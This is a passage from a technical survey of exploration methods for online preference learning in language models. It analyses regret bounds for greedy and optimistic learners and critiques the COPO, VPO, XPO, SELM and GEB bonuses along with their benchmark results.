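The proof is easiest to follow for direct rewards. The latest reward estimate fits all the past data, so its squared errors under the policies π₁, …, π_{t−1} add up to at most 72 log(2NT³/δ). The probability of any response under π′ is at most e^(2/β) times its probability under any of those policies. The squared error under π′ is therefore at most e^(2/β) times the average past squared error, which falls like 1/t, and summing over the rounds gives a factor of log T. The argument doesn't depend on which responses are uncertain, so it doesn't need the eluder dimension. For general preferences, the proven bound has a factor of e^(3/β)/β without the eluder dimension, or e^(1/β)/β with it.

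### What the constants cost

The table omits logarithmic factors, including log N. The last column shows when an optimistic learner's √T bound is smaller than the bound in that row. The √T bound is √(d_E T), which Wang and colleagues prove for both kinds of feedback, or √(KT) when there are K responses and no prompts. The first row gives the number of comparisons needed to reach a gap of ε, so the alternative there is 1/ε².

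| Source | Learner and feedback | Bound | Factor exponential in 1/β? | Slower rate is better when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Two stages, comparisons | D²/β² + 1/(βε) | Only if D² contains one | ε > β |
| *Logarithmic Regret* | Optimistic, direct rewards | d_E/β | No | T < d_E/β² |
| Ji, Zhao and colleagues | Optimistic, direct rewards | K/β | No | T < K/β² |
| Wu, Shi and colleagues | Optimistic, comparisons | C · d_E/β | No for KL, where C = 1 | T < C²d_E/β² |
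| Wu, Yang and colleagues | Greedy, comparisons | d_E · e^(2/β)/β | Yes | T < d_E · e^(4/β)/β² |
| Wang and colleagues | Greedy, either kind | e^(2/β)/β | Yes | T < e^(4/β)/(β²d_E) |

At β = 0.02, within the range Li and Yan cite for InstructGPT, a candidate policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹. Two candidate policies can differ by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, and e^(2/β)/β is about 10⁴⁵. The gap of a policy that is optimal for some candidate reward is never more than 2, so the greedy bounds are vacuous until T is on the order of 10⁴⁵. A larger reward range weakens the bounds further, because the exponents grow in proportion to it.

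In the offline theorem of Wu, Yang and colleagues, greedy learning from a fixed dataset reaches a gap of ε with 6e^(2/β+1)/β times log(N/δ)/ε times a coverage coefficient comparisons. The first factor is about 120 at β = 1 and 2 × 10⁴⁶ at β = 0.02.

Wang and colleagues find that their greedy bound is smaller than the optimistic one when e^(2/β) log T is below the eluder dimension d_E. For T = 10,000 rounds, this threshold is about 68 at β = 1, about 200,000 at β = 0.2 and more than 10⁴⁴ at β = 0.02. Greedy sampling therefore has the better guarantee only when the penalty is strong or the reward class is very complex.

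The experiments fit this pattern but are small. Wu, Yang and colleagues test only β = 1, with six responses, and find slightly higher regret for the greedy learner than for the optimistic one. That β is at least 50 times InstructGPT's. Wang and colleagues vary β from 2 down to 0.0005, with direct rewards, three prompts, three responses and five candidate rewards. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling has much lower regret at large and moderate β, but the optimistic learner has lower regret once β is small enough. Their theorem cannot explain the greedy results over much of this range, because at β = 0.1 the leading factor in its regret bound is already about 5 billion, while regret over 5,000 rounds cannot exceed 10,000.

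### When greedy sampling fails at small β

An example shows that greedy sampling needs an exponential factor in the worst case, so a better proof could not remove it. The example adapts Xie and colleagues' two-response case, in which online DPO almost never finds the better response, to satisfy every assumption of the greedy theorems. Response A has reward 1, response B has reward 0, and the reference policy produces A with probability ε = e^(−1/(2β)). The learner considers two candidate rewards, the true one and one that gives both responses 0.

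If the learner starts with the second candidate and keeps its current estimate when there is a tie, it stays at the reference policy until A appears, as in the original example. With probability about 37%, A takes more than 1/(2ε) rounds to appear, which is 36 billion rounds at β = 0.02. Each round without A adds about 1/2 to the regret (a reward of 1 minus a KL penalty of 1/2), so the regret reaches about 18 billion.

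This is compatible with logarithmic regret, because a bound of 10⁴⁵ · log T allows regret to grow linearly for a very long time. An optimistic learner tries A in the first round and avoids the delay. The eluder dimension of this two-candidate class is only of order log T, and the optimistic bound is of order 1/β up to logarithms.

How large the factor has to be depends on the reference policy. Let M be the largest factor by which π′ can raise a response's probability above its reference probability, and let Δ = r̂ − r⋆. For any earlier policy π_i, Jensen's inequality gives

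Var_π′(Δ) ≤ M · E[(Δ(x,y₁) − Δ(x,y₂))²], with y₁ from π_i and y₂ from π_ref.

The right side is M times the error on the kind of pair the greedy learner compared in round i. Averaging over past rounds, as Wang and colleagues do, gives regret of order M/β up to logarithms. M is at most e^(1/β), and also at most 1 divided by the smallest reference probability. In the example, M is about e²⁵ because A is so rare. If the reference policy produced A and B equally often, M would be at most 2 at any β, and greedy sampling would work well even at β = 0.02.

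This improvement depends on drawing the comparison partner from the reference policy. Suppose A and B are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards 1 and 1/2, but the learner's first estimate gives A a reward of 0. At β = 0.02, its policy produces A about once in 72 billion rounds. A greedy learner that observes rewards directly will in practice see only B, whose reward it already predicts correctly, so it won't discover its mistake about A. If it instead compares its response with one from the reference policy, A appears in half the pairs. A beats B 62% of the time instead of the predicted 38%, so a few dozen comparisons are usually enough to correct the estimate. The simulations in which greedy sampling lost at small β used direct rewards, so they had no reference partner.

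The positive and negative results are therefore consistent, because they rest on different assumptions. Greedy sampling is efficient if β is large relative to the reward range, or if the reference policy already produces the responses that matter and continues to supply one of the two responses in each comparison. Optimism is needed when a good response is rare and other responses provide no information about its reward. For a language model, almost every long response is individually rare, so M can be enormous. The coefficient D² can still be moderate, because a linear reward lets the learner predict a rare response's reward from common responses with similar features.

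## Replacing the bonus with counts in a language model

The exploration bonus in the regret theorem is a matrix norm of a policy's average features, which is hard to optimise over a language model's weights. To obtain a training loss, Bai and colleagues' algorithm, COPO, replaces the reward estimate with DPO and the matrix norm with a visit count, which a small neural network estimates.

### A DPO loss with a bonus

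COPO trains the policy π to maximise

−L_DPO(π) + α · E[1/√(N(x,y) + λ)], with y drawn from π(·|x).

L_DPO is the DPO loss, N(x,y) is the number of times response y to prompt x occurs in earlier data, and α is the weight of the bonus. This weight is the radius ρ of the confidence set in the theorem, but a hyperparameter in COPO, which Bai and colleagues set to 0.1 for one model and 0.01 for another.

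With a bonus added, minimising the DPO loss is no longer equivalent to fitting a reward and then maximising it under the KL penalty. Suppose annotators have compared responses A and B to a prompt, but never C. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so a policy can move nearly all its probability to C without changing the loss, as long as that ratio stays the same. C has the largest bonus, so this move improves COPO's objective for every α > 0, even if C is gibberish. Under the theorem's objective, the same move would incur a KL penalty of about β log(1/π_ref(C|x)).

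In practice, training stops well short of this extreme because it makes one pass over the data at a low learning rate and estimates the bonus from responses the model has generated. The training procedure, not the objective, therefore limits exploration.

Bai and colleagues write the gradient of the bonus as an average over the reference policy's responses, weighted by exp(r̂/β), where r̂ is DPO's implicit reward. This weight equals π/π_ref, so it only converts the average into one over the current policy's responses. They interpret it as steering the model towards responses with high reward as well as low counts. But the bonus raises the probability of responses with low counts whatever their reward, and only the DPO term favours high-reward ones.

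COPO also makes each newly trained policy the reference for the next iteration, whereas the theorem measures every policy against one fixed reference. If the reward estimate stayed the same over three iterations, these resets would have the same effect as dividing β by three.

### Counts instead of a matrix norm

To justify the count, Bai and colleagues consider a finite number of prompts and responses, with a separate one-hot feature for each prompt–response pair. They state that

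‖μ(π)‖_{V⁻¹} = E[1/√(N(x,y) + λ)].

Suppose for now that V is diagonal, with entries N(x,y) + λ. Let p(x,y) be the probability of drawing prompt x and then response y. The left side is then √(Σ p²/(N + λ)), and the right side is Σ p/√(N + λ). The norm of an average is at most the average of the norms, so the left side is smaller unless a single pair has all the probability. For a uniform policy over four responses to one prompt, with N + λ = 1 for each, the left side is √(4 · (1/4)²) = 0.5 and the right side is 1. With 20,000 equally likely prompts and one response to each, the left side is about 0.007 and the right side is still 1.

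Overestimating the bonus preserves optimism, but it can change which policy the learner chooses. In the four-response example, the matrix norm rises from 0.5 to 1 as the policy concentrates on one response, while the count bonus stays at 1.

Comparisons cause a more serious problem because they produce a matrix with nonzero off-diagonal entries. Each comparison adds 1 to each response's diagonal entry and −1 to the two off-diagonal entries that link the responses. The count formula drops the off-diagonal entries, which can make the bonus far too small, as it would for B in the A–B–C example.

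The problem is even clearer when responses fall into two groups that are never compared with each other. Suppose annotators compare A with B 1,000 times and C with D 1,000 times. With λ = 1, the count bonus is about 0.03 for every response, but the uncertainty width of the difference between A and C has only fallen from 1.41 before any data to about 1.0. A learner guided by counts would treat all four responses as familiar, although it has no evidence about whether A is better than C.

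### Estimating a count from random signs

A language model rarely produces the same long response twice, so exact counts are of little use. COPO instead uses a pseudo-count, an estimated count that also rises when similar inputs occur. It gets this estimate from a coin-flipping network, which Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023) introduced in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*.

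Each time an input occurs, the method labels it with a new vector of random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The network learns to predict these labels by minimizing squared error. Because the labels are noise, the best prediction for an input is the average of all the labels it has received. As the input recurs, positive and negative signs cancel and the average shrinks towards zero.

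For example, suppose an input occurs three times and receives the labels

(+1, −1, +1, +1), (+1, +1, −1, +1) and (−1, +1, +1, +1).

Their average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1). The mean of the squared entries is (1/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 + 1)/4 = 1/3, the reciprocal of the count. These signs give exactly 1/3, but other draws would give it only on average. In the square of a sum of n signs, each sign multiplied by itself contributes 1, and the products of different signs average zero. The expected square of the sum is therefore n, and the expected square of the average is n/n² = 1/n. The square root of the network's mean squared output then gives the bonus, 1/√n.

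More signs make the estimate more reliable. Lobel and colleagues show that one squared average has variance 2/n² − 2/n³, and that averaging over d signs divides this variance by d. With the 20 signs that COPO uses, the typical error for a large count is about 32% of 1/n, which leads to an error of about 16% in the bonus. These figures assume that the network reproduces every average exactly.

Lobel and colleagues warn that the network's output tends to be close to zero on inputs very different from its training data, which wrongly implies a high count. They correct this by adding the output of a second network with random, frozen weights, scaled so that a new input starts with a pseudo-count of about 1. Bai and colleagues describe no such correction, and without one the least familiar responses could receive the smallest bonus.

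The method is more closely connected to the regret theorem than its use for counting suggests. For a linear network with inputs sᵢ, Lobel and colleagues show that the expected squared output at s is sᵀ(Σ sᵢsᵢᵀ)⁻¹s. This equals 1/N for one-hot inputs and in general has the form of a squared uncertainty width. If the inputs were the feature differences zᵢ of the compared pairs, the expected squared output at v would be vᵀ(Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ)⁻¹v, which is the squared width in the repaired regret proof, apart from λ. COPO instead uses single responses as inputs and a nonlinear network with a hidden layer of 32 units.

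Computing the width directly would also be feasible. COPO's features are the 4,096 entries of the model's last hidden state, so the design matrix would have about 17 million entries, which is 0.2% of the number of weights in an 8-billion-parameter model.

### How COPO collects and counts responses

Bai and colleagues test COPO on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, open models from 2023 and 2024. They use UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 prompts with two existing responses each. Training runs for three iterations, each on a different portion of the prompts. The current model generates one new response per prompt, and PairRM, a reward model with 0.4 billion parameters, ranks it against the two existing ones without human judgment. The highest-ranked and lowest-ranked of the three form the pair for the DPO loss.

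Including existing responses avoids the failure in the proof's protocol, where a policy could keep comparing one response with itself. But COPO samples at temperature 0, so the model always picks its most likely next token and gives the same response to a prompt every time. Bai and colleagues note that new data from a deterministic policy would not widen coverage. The bonus can change the data only if it alters the weights enough to change which token is most likely at some step.

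COPO does not always count the same responses it compares. The coin-flipping network trains on every response the model generates. If a new response ranks second of three, its count rises, but the DPO loss compares the two existing responses, which the network does not count. Since each iteration uses new prompts, exact prompt–response pairs should almost never recur. Differences in the pseudo-count therefore depend almost entirely on how the network generalises between hidden states.

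### Benchmark results

The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent. SELM is a competing method that builds optimism into the preference loss.

| Model and data | Method | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Online DPO | 20.53 | 22.12 | 22.19 |
| | SELM | 20.52 | 21.84 | 24.25 |
| | COPO | 26.43 | 27.21 | 26.91 |
| Llama-3-8B | Online DPO | 30.89 | 33.91 | 33.17 |
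| | SELM | 31.09 | 33.53 | 34.67 |
| | COPO | 33.68 | 34.30 | 35.54 |
| Llama-3-8B, 20% of data | Online DPO | 26.60 | 28.01 | 28.16 |
| | SELM | 27.81 | 28.79 | 29.25 |
| | COPO | 28.32 | 30.14 | 31.80 |

COPO scores highest in every comparison of third iterations. But on the full Llama-3 data it leads SELM by only 0.87 points, and without the length correction SELM leads, 34.78 to 32.94. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a raw win rate near 33% has a standard error of about 1.7 points from the choice of prompts alone. Bai and colleagues give one score per setting, with no error bars. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which compares active and random data selection in online DPO, reports means and variances over several random seeds.

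The timing of COPO's advantage is hard to explain by exploration. In the first iteration, the responses come from the starting model, before any training with the bonus, yet COPO leads online DPO after that iteration by 5.9 points on Zephyr and 2.8 on Llama-3. By the third iteration, when bonus-trained models have supplied data, the leads have narrowed to 4.7 and 2.4. Bai and colleagues also add the bonus to KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad labels instead of pairs, and the gain falls from 2.1 points in the first iteration to 1.2 in the third.

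A difference in training methods may explain part of the early lead. Bai and colleagues train COPO with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model, while the baseline scores come from training all the weights. They present this as evidence that COPO works with less computation, but it also means that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bonus.

Their test of different bonus weights on Llama-3 helps separate the two effects. Reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 still leaves COPO 2.0 points ahead of online DPO after the first iteration, so most of the initial lead does not depend on the larger bonus. By the third iteration, the lead is 0.6 points at α = 0.01 and 2.4 at α = 0.1, which suggests that the larger bonus helps later on. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the final score from 35.54 to 34.82. A run with LoRA and α = 0 would measure the bonus's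 contribution directly, but the reported tests do not include one.

The 20% test gives the best evidence for exploration. COPO's lead over online DPO grows from 1.7 points to 2.1 and then 3.6, as expected if the bonus improved the data for later iterations. Wider coverage should also matter most when the dataset is small. But the test is a single series of runs, and it still compares LoRA with full training.

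Bai and colleagues suspect that the bonus encourages longer responses because length can make a response look new. On Zephyr, the average length of COPO's responses rises from 1,655 to 1,739 characters between the second and third iterations, while its length-controlled score falls slightly. But online DPO, which has no bonus, also reaches an average of 1,717 characters, and COPO's responses on Llama-3 become shorter. The evidence for a length effect is therefore weak.

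The choice of judge has a larger effect than the choice of exploration method. Replacing PairRM with an 8-billion-parameter reward model raises COPO's Llama-3 score from 35.54 to 41.78 and SELM's from 34.67 to 39.21. Bai and colleagues attribute COPO's larger gain to wider coverage, which makes accurate judgements more valuable. With best-of-5 sampling, a simpler way to explore, online DPO reaches 34.12.

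These experiments cannot test the √T rate because they contain only three policy updates and measure win rates instead of regret. The bound is also far too loose to be useful at this scale. With 4,096 features, B = 1, λ = 4, δ = 0.05 and 60,000 comparisons, the repaired proof gives a regret bound of about 75 million, while keeping the starting model would give regret of at most 120,000. At most, the results show that a count-like bonus can accompany better benchmark scores on two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

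### Later versions of the idea

*AERO* (2026) includes COPO as a baseline, but describes its version as an adaptation, not an exact reproduction. This adaptation discards the dataset's existing responses and samples new ones from the current policy, so that every method uses the same number of judgements. A second variant also updates the coin-flipping network continually, adding to its training data the one of three candidate responses that is left out of the DPO pair.

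Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, compute a matrix-based bonus without a coin-flipping network. They average a response's last-layer hidden states over its tokens, project the average to a 512-dimensional vector h, and use hᵀΣ⁻¹h as the bonus, where Σ is built like the design matrix but from single feature vectors. Averaging over tokens was more than twice as sample-efficient as using only the last token's hidden state. The bonus measures how unusual a single response is, so it shares COPO's mismatch with comparison data, but their tasks do not need comparisons because a program can check the answers.

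In one experiment, the model generated a large pool of answers, and the bonus selected a varied subset to check. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this improved checking efficiency by more than 50% on four of the tasks. The benefit depends on the quality of the features, and weaker models gained nothing or did worse. The method also did not help with high-temperature samples, which Tuyls and colleagues suspect look new because they are incoherent.

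Tuyls and colleagues also add the bonus to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers per question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the resulting 7-billion-parameter model was as likely to produce at least one correct answer in 80 attempts as a model trained with plain GRPO was in 256. During training, they reset Σ for every batch. The bonus therefore encourages variety within a group of answers but, unlike the theorem's design matrix, does not record what the model tried in earlier batches. They leave exploration without checkable rewards to future work.

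*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies coin-flipping networks to reasoning. Its method, MERCI, estimates a pseudo-count at every token and adds a bonus to the reward for a correct answer. To compute the bonus, MERCI sums the squared uncertainties along a response and takes the square root. Over 100 tokens with an uncertainty of 1 each, this gives 10, whereas adding the uncertainties directly would overestimate the bonus as 100. COPO's count formula makes a similar overestimate when it averages norms over prompts and responses. MERCI discards most of the bonus, keeping it only on runs of adjacent tokens with high values, because a bonus on every token makes training unstable. *Count Counts* reports better results than strong baselines on mathematics and database queries.

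Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, study tree search, in which a model explores alternative reasoning steps and each branch's bonus depends on its visit count. Ordinary counts treat two wordings of the same idea as unrelated. In a simplified bandit problem where every inferior option has m equivalent wordings, they prove that separate counts eventually lead to m times as much regret as shared counts. They instead attach a linear coin-flipping network to the policy's hidden states. With the trained policy held fixed, searching with this network instead of ordinary counts raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.79 percentage points for one model and 2.71 for another.

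Novelty bonuses do not always help. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) rewards a search agent for retrieving a set of passages that no other attempt in the same batch has retrieved. The range of problems the agent could solve grew less than it did with the plain task reward, although a hardware conflict ended the bonus run after 700 of its 1,000 steps. The paper attributes the smaller growth to the starting model already trying 40 to 45 different query sequences per problem, which left little variety for the bonus to add.

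## Writing optimism into the preference loss

Three methods published in May 2024 change the loss that fits the reward, so that among rewards that explain the comparisons about equally well, the learner picks one that gives a high value. They need no confidence set or count. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi, Cen and colleagues, 2024) introduced VPO. Xie and colleagues introduced exploratory preference optimization (XPO). *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SELM, one of the baselines in COPO's experiments.

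### A penalty in place of a confidence set

Let J⋆(r) be the highest KL-regularised value that any policy could reach if r were the true reward. The optimistic learner of the regret proof maximises J⋆(r) over a confidence set. VPO instead minimises

ℓ(r) − α J⋆(r)

over all candidate rewards, where ℓ is the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons and α is the optimism weight described earlier. The learner never has to compute an ellipsoid, for which large neural networks have no tractable equivalent.

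In the linear model, a short calculation shows what bonus this loss implies. Approximate ℓ near its minimum θ̂ by a quadratic with curvature matrix H, and let v(π) be a policy's average features minus those of a fixed calibration policy. Maximising over θ then gives each policy the optimistic value

⟨θ̂, v(π)⟩ + (α/2)‖v(π)‖²_{H⁻¹}, minus the KL penalty.

This bonus is proportional to the squared width, so it shrinks faster than the confidence set's bonus, which is proportional to the width. Between the first and the hundredth comparison along one direction, the squared-width bonus falls by a factor of 100, compared with 10 for the confidence set's bonus. The optimistic value can therefore drop below the true value, by at most ρ²/(2α), where ρ is the confidence radius measured with H. With α of order √T, the total shortfall is small enough that the regret is again of order d√T, as long as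 each comparison reduces the width of v(π_t). As in the repaired proof, this reduction requires the second response to come from the policy that v(π) subtracts.

### Deriving VPO's bonus

Adding a constant to every reward leaves ℓ unchanged but raises J⋆ by that constant, so the loss above has no minimum unless the constant is fixed. VPO's calibration condition fixes it by requiring rewards to average zero under a policy π_cal that the developer chooses in advance. The condition does not rule out any pattern of preferences, because preferences do not depend on the constant.

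For the policy π_r that is optimal for r, the closed form gives

r(x,y) − β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = β log Z(x).

The average of the left side under π_r is J⋆(r). But the right side is the same for every response, so the left side has the same average under any other policy, including π_cal. Since r averages zero there,

J⋆(r) = −β E[log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))], with y drawn from π_cal.

The reference term does not depend on the trained policy, so VPO's loss becomes

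L_DPO(π) + αβ E[log π(y|x)], with y drawn from π_cal,

where L_DPO is summed over the comparisons. Minimising the second term lowers the probability of responses that π_cal tends to produce. If π_cal is the reference policy, the value J⋆(r) equals β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), and the learner receives credit for moving away from familiar responses. For offline data Mei and colleagues reverse the sign, which keeps the policy near π_cal.

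As with COPO's loss, the policy can move its probability to a response that annotators have never compared. Here the added term has no lower bound, so the loss keeps falling as that response's implicit reward grows. The theorem rules this out by bounding the norm of θ, but the training loss for a language model has no such bound.

The loss is also harder to optimise than DPO's. Xie and colleagues note that the optimistic term makes it non-convex even for policies that are log-linear in fixed features, and expect optimisation to get harder as β shrinks. Their theorem, like VPO's, assumes that the learner finds the minimum.

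### Linear and general guarantees

| Method | Responses compared | Responses the bonus makes less likely | Main guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPO | Both from the current policy | Those of a fixed π_cal | √T regret for linear rewards, with a factor exponential in 1/β |
| XPO | One from the current policy, one from π_ref | Those of π_ref | Gap of order 1/√T for general policy classes, with no such factor |
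| SELM, as run | Best and worst of one new response and two existing ones | The new response | None for this version; √T regret for a variant close to XPO |

VPO's theorem assumes a linear reward whose parameter has length at most B. Its regret bound is of order exp(2B + B/β) · √(κdT), where κ is the largest ratio of π_cal's probabilities to π_ref's. The sampling rule offers a natural explanation for the factor exp(B/β). VPO is optimistic about differences from π_cal but draws both responses from π_t, under which a response can be up to exp(2B/β) times rarer than under π_ref, and exp(B/β) is the square root of that ratio. The theorem also sets α in proportion to exp(−2B − B/β), which is about 3 × 10⁻²³ at B = 1 and β = 0.02, so there is effectively no optimism.

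The dependence on d is also understated. The proof covers a finite list of rewards and leaves the linear case to a covering argument. The first step of the proof introduces the logarithm of the list's length, which grows like d for a d-dimensional class. With the α given in the paper, the stated √d becomes d^(3/2), although a better choice of α should reduce it to d.

XPO's analysis rests on an identity that holds for any reward. Write r̂_π = β log(π/π_ref) for a policy's implicit reward. For any policy ν,

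J(π⋆) − J(π) = β E_ν[log π − log π⋆] + (E_π[r̂_π − r⋆] − E_ν[r̂_π − r⋆]).

The bonus controls the first term by lowering log π on ν's responses. The bracket is the error in the predicted reward difference between π and ν, and comparing responses from those two policies measures exactly this difference. XPO takes ν = π_ref, draws one response from π_t and the other from π_ref, and minimises

L_DPO(π) + α Σᵢ log π(ỹᵢ|xᵢ),

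where ỹᵢ is the reference policy's response in round i and this α absorbs VPO's factor β.

The theorem requires a finite policy class Π that contains the best policy, and a bound V_max/β on the size of log(π/π_ref) for every policy in it. With total rewards between 0 and R_max, the best policy that XPO produces has a gap of at most order

(V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √(C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T).

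Xie and colleagues expect V_max to be about R_max for log-linear policies. If so, the bound has no factor exponential in 1/β, so β can shrink as T grows, and the theorem then also bounds the gap in reward alone.

The coverability coefficient C_cov replaces the number of features. For one prompt, it equals the sum, over responses, of the highest probability that any policy in Π gives that response. With two responses, it is at most 2 for every β, so XPO avoids the exponential delay of greedy sampling in the example with one good, rare response.

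However, coverability does not recover the linear result. Suppose the responses' feature vectors cover the unit sphere in 10 dimensions evenly, the reference policy is uniform, B = 1 and β = 0.02. Each response can be the most likely one under some policy, and C_cov is about 340,000, even though ten numbers determine the reward. For linear problems, Xie and colleagues use a more general version of the theorem. Its complexity measure, the sequential extrapolation coefficient, accounts for how errors on one response carry over to others.

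SELM begins from the same kind of loss but measures each reward relative to its average under π_ref. This is VPO's calibration condition with π_cal = π_ref, and it leads to the same term, αβ times the reference policy's average of log π. Zhang and colleagues prove regret of order √(D · exp(2R_max) · T · log(|Π|/δ)) and credit the technique to Xie and colleagues. For log-linear policies, the complexity measure D and log|Π| are both roughly proportional to d, so the regret is of order d√T, as in the linear theorem. But R_max here bounds log(π/π_ref), with no division by β. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.02, that logarithm can approach 50, so the printed bound can include a factor of up to e⁵⁰. The corresponding assumption for XPO does divide by β, which suggests an error in SELM's statement.

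The algorithm used in SELM's experiments differs further in that it resets the reference after every iteration, as COPO does, and applies the bonus to the response that the previous policy generated. If the ranker judges that response the best of the three, the DPO loss treats it as the preferred response while the bonus pushes its probability down.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the bonus does not penalise good responses, because it lowers the probability only of those drawn from a policy that minimises implicit reward under a KL constraint. That policy is proportional to π · exp(−r̂_π/β), which simplifies to π_ref. They have therefore restated that the bonus penalises the reference policy's responses, whether good or bad.

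### The objection that the bonus is constant

Li, Oh and Li (2025) argue in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that this family of bonuses fails to produce optimism. By the closed form, J⋆(r) is the average of β log Z(x), where Z(x) is the reference policy's average of exp(r/β). If the reward is written as DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), then exp(r/β) = π/π_ref. The average of this ratio under π_ref is 1, so Z(x) = 1 and log Z(x) = 0. The bonus is therefore zero for every policy, and a learner that includes it ends up with the same policies as plain DPO.

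The algebra is correct, but it depends on how the reward is written. DPO's full expression for the reward is β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The second term is the value that optimism is meant to increase, so leaving it out gives every reward the same best value by definition.

Suppose there is no prompt, β = 1, and the reference policy produces A and B equally often. The table gives J⋆(r) under four ways of fixing the constant.

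| How the constant is fixed | A better by 2 | Equal rewards | A worse by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π_cal always produces B | 1.43 | 0 | −0.57 |
| π_cal always produces A | −0.57 | 0 | 1.43 |
| π_cal = π_ref | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 |

All four rows describe the same preferences, so the calibration condition resolves the objection. Once π_cal is fixed, the bonus depends on the policy. But the choice of π_cal also determines what the learner is optimistic about. If π_cal always produces A, the bonus favours reward estimates in which A is worse relative to other responses. This is how VPO could keep suppressing the best response in Li and Yan's example, where the calibration policy already favoured that response.

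The developer first picks any distribution, then sets the reward's free constant so that the reward averages zero under it. Li and colleagues are therefore wrong to reply that such a distribution is unobtainable in practice, and they assume the same condition for their own regret bound. Their sounder objection is that VPO's implementation uses rejected responses in place of draws from π_cal. The theorem needs a calibration policy that is independent of the algorithm, but which responses are rejected depends on the algorithm's choices and the annotators' answers.

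They also acknowledge that SELM's relative reward leaves a non-constant term. Their lemma therefore applies to the uncalibrated formula, not to the losses the three methods minimise.

### Other divergences

When another divergence replaces the usual (reverse) KL penalty, the uncalibrated bonus is no longer constant, and Li and colleagues show that it pulls the policy towards the reference. For forward KL, the bonus is the average of log(π/π_ref) under the reference policy, which is never positive and reaches zero only when π = π_ref. For the Hellinger distance, it is the average of √(π/π_ref) under the same policy, which is also highest at π = π_ref. They prove the same result for a wide range of f-divergences, including the Jensen–Shannon and chi-squared divergences.

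Their conclusion that the earlier constructions cannot extend beyond reverse KL also depends on the missing constant. If we calibrate every reward to average zero under π_ref, the reference policy has value zero, since its penalty is zero under any divergence. J⋆(r) is therefore never negative, and it is positive whenever the optimal policy differs from the reference.

For forward KL, the calibrated bonus is β(E[log u + 1/u] − 1), where u = π/π_ref and the average is over the reference policy. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the calibrated bonus is 1.27β, while the uncalibrated one is −0.51β. The calibrated bonus again rewards moving away from the reference.

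### A replacement bonus and its definition of optimism

The general exploratory bonus (GEB) of Li and colleagues passes the reward through a function that depends on the reference policy before computing the best attainable value. For reverse KL the bonus reduces to

E[u(π(y|x))], with y drawn from π_ref,

where u can be any suitable decreasing function. They test −π, 1/π and the inverse hyperbolic tangent of 1 − π, leaving out constants. The choice u = 1 − log π gives back the bonus of XPO and SELM. In training they apply the bonus only to rejected responses, so that it does not lower the probability of preferred ones.

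These functions behave very differently on long texts. If a response has 200 tokens with a typical probability of 0.4 each, π is about 10⁻⁸⁰, so −π is almost zero and 1/π is about 10⁸⁰. The logarithm of π avoids these extremes because it is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

GEB satisfies optimism under a definition that Li and colleagues introduce themselves. A bonus L is optimistic if

∂²L / ∂π(y|x) ∂π_s(y|x) < 0,

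where π_s is the distribution that supplies the responses, in their analysis the reference policy. The incentive to raise a response's probability must be greater when that response is rarer under π_s.

This differs from optimism in the confidence-set sense, which requires the learner's estimate of a policy's value to be at least its true value. The derivative condition constrains only a sign, so multiplying a valid bonus by a billionth leaves it valid. The condition also does not depend on the comparison data, so two responses that are equally rare under π_ref are treated alike, even if annotators have compared one a thousand times and the other never.

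The linear model's bonus can violate the definition. If two wordings have identical features, a comparison involving either one gives the same information about both, so their uncertainty is identical however rare one is. GEB would add a larger incentive for the rarer wording.

The accompanying regret theorem does not close the gap, because its bound is of order T, multiplied by R_max · e^(4R_max) and further factors. Such a bound allows the same shortfall in every round, so it does not imply that the learner improves. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, ICLR 2026) still says in its abstract that GEB "provably satisfies the optimism principle". In the 2025 version, that principle is the derivative condition.

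### Experimental results

The VPO paper tests regret directly in a linear problem with 50 responses, 10 features and β = 5. In this problem and in a ten-response bandit with β = 1, VPO with a well-chosen α had lower long-run regret than maximum likelihood without a bonus, but slightly higher regret in the first 100 iterations. Both values of β are far above those used for language models.

Early results on language models were mixed. Mei and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B with VPO for three iterations and report length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 scores of 22.53, 21.84 and 22.15 per cent. They highlight the first, which is 2 points above the DPO score listed with COPO's results but was reached before any VPO-trained model had generated data. By the third iteration VPO had no lead. In a summarisation task with Google's PaLM 2 models, VPO's win rate fluctuated more than online DPO's during training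 but ended higher, and the larger of two bonus weights did better.

SELM's scores on Zephyr, also listed with COPO's, exceed DPO's only in the third iteration, which is the pattern exploration should produce. Its gains on other benchmarks are small. SELM scored 7.61 to DPO's 7.46 on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, and averaged 58.9 to DPO's 58.4 over six academic benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues reduced α to 0.0001, SELM behaved much like DPO, and a large α made it less effective. Xie and colleagues describe a preliminary experiment in which XPO matched DPO variants with significantly less preference data.

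Li and colleagues later ran all three methods under the same protocol, with three iterations on UltraFeedback prompts and an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplying the preferences. The table gives percentage win rates against the starting model on held-out prompts, with the usual KL penalty.

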